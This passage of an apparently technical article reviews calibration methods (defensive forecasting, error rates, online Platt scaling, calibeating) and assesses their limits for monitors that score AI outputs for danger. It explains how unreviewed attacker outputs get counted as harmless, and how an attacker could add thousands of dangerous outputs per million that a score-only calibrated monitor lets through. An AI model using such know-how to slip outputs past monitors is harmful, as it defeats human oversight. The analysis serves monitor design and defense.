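- If S(p) is zero for some forecast, the forecaster chooses that forecast and the Skeptic gains nothing.
- If S(p) is always positive, the forecaster chooses p = 1. Since y can't exceed 1, the Skeptic can't gain.
- If S(p) is always negative, the forecaster chooses p = 0, and again the Skeptic can't gain.

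A continuous function can't change sign without passing through zero, so there are no other cases. To get calibrated forecasts, the forecaster plays against a Skeptic who would profit from any miscalibration. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes the approach as making predictions by correcting past mistakes. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) traces the continuous version to earlier work by Levin.

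The theorem is consistent with the earlier impossibility result. Against an opponent who always does the opposite of the forecast, the forecasts approach 50%, some just above and some just below. A continuous betting rule places almost the same bet on all of these forecasts, and the event follows about half of them. Only a rule that jumps at exactly 50% could detect the error.

### How fast the error shrinks

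Foster and Vohra's method has an expected total error of at most about T^(2/3), apart from constant factors. This bound comes from a trade-off in choosing the number of grid points, m. Rounding forecasts to the grid adds about T/m to the total, and random error adds about √(Tm). Setting m to T^(1/3) makes both terms T^(2/3).

This remained the best known rate until *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024) proved that a slightly smaller exponent is possible. That proof didn't specify how much smaller, a question that *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (2026) addresses. According to *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026), the best lower bound is about T^0.544, so no method can guarantee a smaller exponent. Smooth calibration, which treats nearly equal forecasts alike, allows a rate of √T, and *A Matching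 Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) presents a matching lower bound.

These rates are slow for rare events. If we set the constant factors to 1 for illustration, a total error of T^(2/3) after a million forecasts averages 1% per forecast, which is 100 times a base rate of 1 in 10,000. Even at the lower bound, the average would be about 0.18%, compared with 0.01% for a monitor that always reports zero at that base rate. The guaranteed error is larger than that monitor's because the guarantees also cover streams in which dangerous outputs are common.

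### Online Platt scaling and calibeating

A forecaster can satisfy these guarantees without looking at the outputs. Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, note that methods of this kind predict roughly the running average of past outcomes, which is calibrated but "arguably not useful". Their method therefore starts from a trained classifier and updates its probabilities as labels arrive.

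Online Platt scaling adjusts the two numbers of the Platt curve after every label. Here the curve multiplies the classifier's log-odds by a and adds b. For any sequence of cases, Gupta and Ramdas prove that one version's total log loss exceeds that of the best fixed pair (a, b) by at most

22B ln(BT),

where B limits the size of a and b, by requiring a² + b² ≤ B². In one simulation, the base rate fell steadily from 95% to 5%. The original classifier became less and less accurate, while the updated one adapted well.

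The best fixed curve may be miscalibrated, and an opponent can still defeat any deterministic forecast. Gupta and Ramdas address this with calibeating, a technique that Foster and Hart developed to improve an existing forecaster. It uses the original forecasts only to sort cases into bins. If the event followed 85% of past forecasts between 70% and 80%, the new forecast for that bin is 85%. A second version randomises the forecasts as Foster and Vohra did. Gupta and Ramdas state that the combined method is calibrated even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. They give equal credit for the main idea to Kuleshov and Ermon, who combined binning with randomised forecasts in 2017.

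Both parts need changes for rare events. The theorem assumes that the classifier's scores lie between 1% and 99%, but most outputs in a monitored stream should score far below 1%. Raising low scores to 1% would satisfy this assumption, and with B = 2 the curve could still map 1% to 0.01%. The permitted excess loss over a million outputs would then be about 640, which is large compared with the total loss of about 1,020 from reporting a base rate of 1 in 10,000 for every output.

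The ten equal-width bins that Gupta and Ramdas use in their experiments are also too wide. In the five-positive example, the isotonic fit gives 99% of outputs a probability below 10%, so they all fall in the lowest bin. Only one of these 990 outputs is positive, so calibeating would report about 0.1% for all of them. Reviewers would no longer see the outputs at ranks 11 to 50, of which 2.5% are dangerous. Narrower bins would separate these outputs from the rest, but each bin would contain fewer positives.

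### What these guarantees require of a monitor

All of these methods need the true label after every forecast. A monitoring team learns the labels of the outputs it reviews, but the attacker's output passes without review. If the team counts every passed output as harmless, each successful attack is labeled harmless and lowers the probabilities in the bulk. A random audit of 1% of outputs has a 1% chance of finding a single attack.

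The guarantees are also easy to satisfy when positives are rare. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer give an extreme example for a weaker condition, which requires only that the forecasts add up to the number of events. A forecaster can meet it to within one event by forecasting 1 when more events have occurred than it has predicted, and 0 otherwise. In a stream with rare dangerous outputs, such a monitor would report 0 until a dangerous output appeared, and then report 1 for the next output, which would almost certainly be harmless. It would meet the condition but miss nearly every dangerous output.

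Full calibration rules out this trick, but a monitor can still be fully calibrated if it reports the base rate for every output. If attackers double the rate of dangerous outputs in a stream from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the monitor can become calibrated again by reporting 0.02% every time.

Even if the team knew the new rate exactly, its decisions might not change. In the ten-attempt example, the bulk contains about 950,000 of every million outputs, and 1,000 of these are dangerous. That is about 0.1%, far below the earlier break-even point of 0.5%. Attackers could add about 3,770 dangerous outputs per million, causing about $3.8 million in losses at $1,000 each, and a team relying on calibrated probabilities based on the score alone would still let them all pass. The team would need information that separates these outputs from the rest of the bulk, such as a record of which users had produced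 flagged outputs before.
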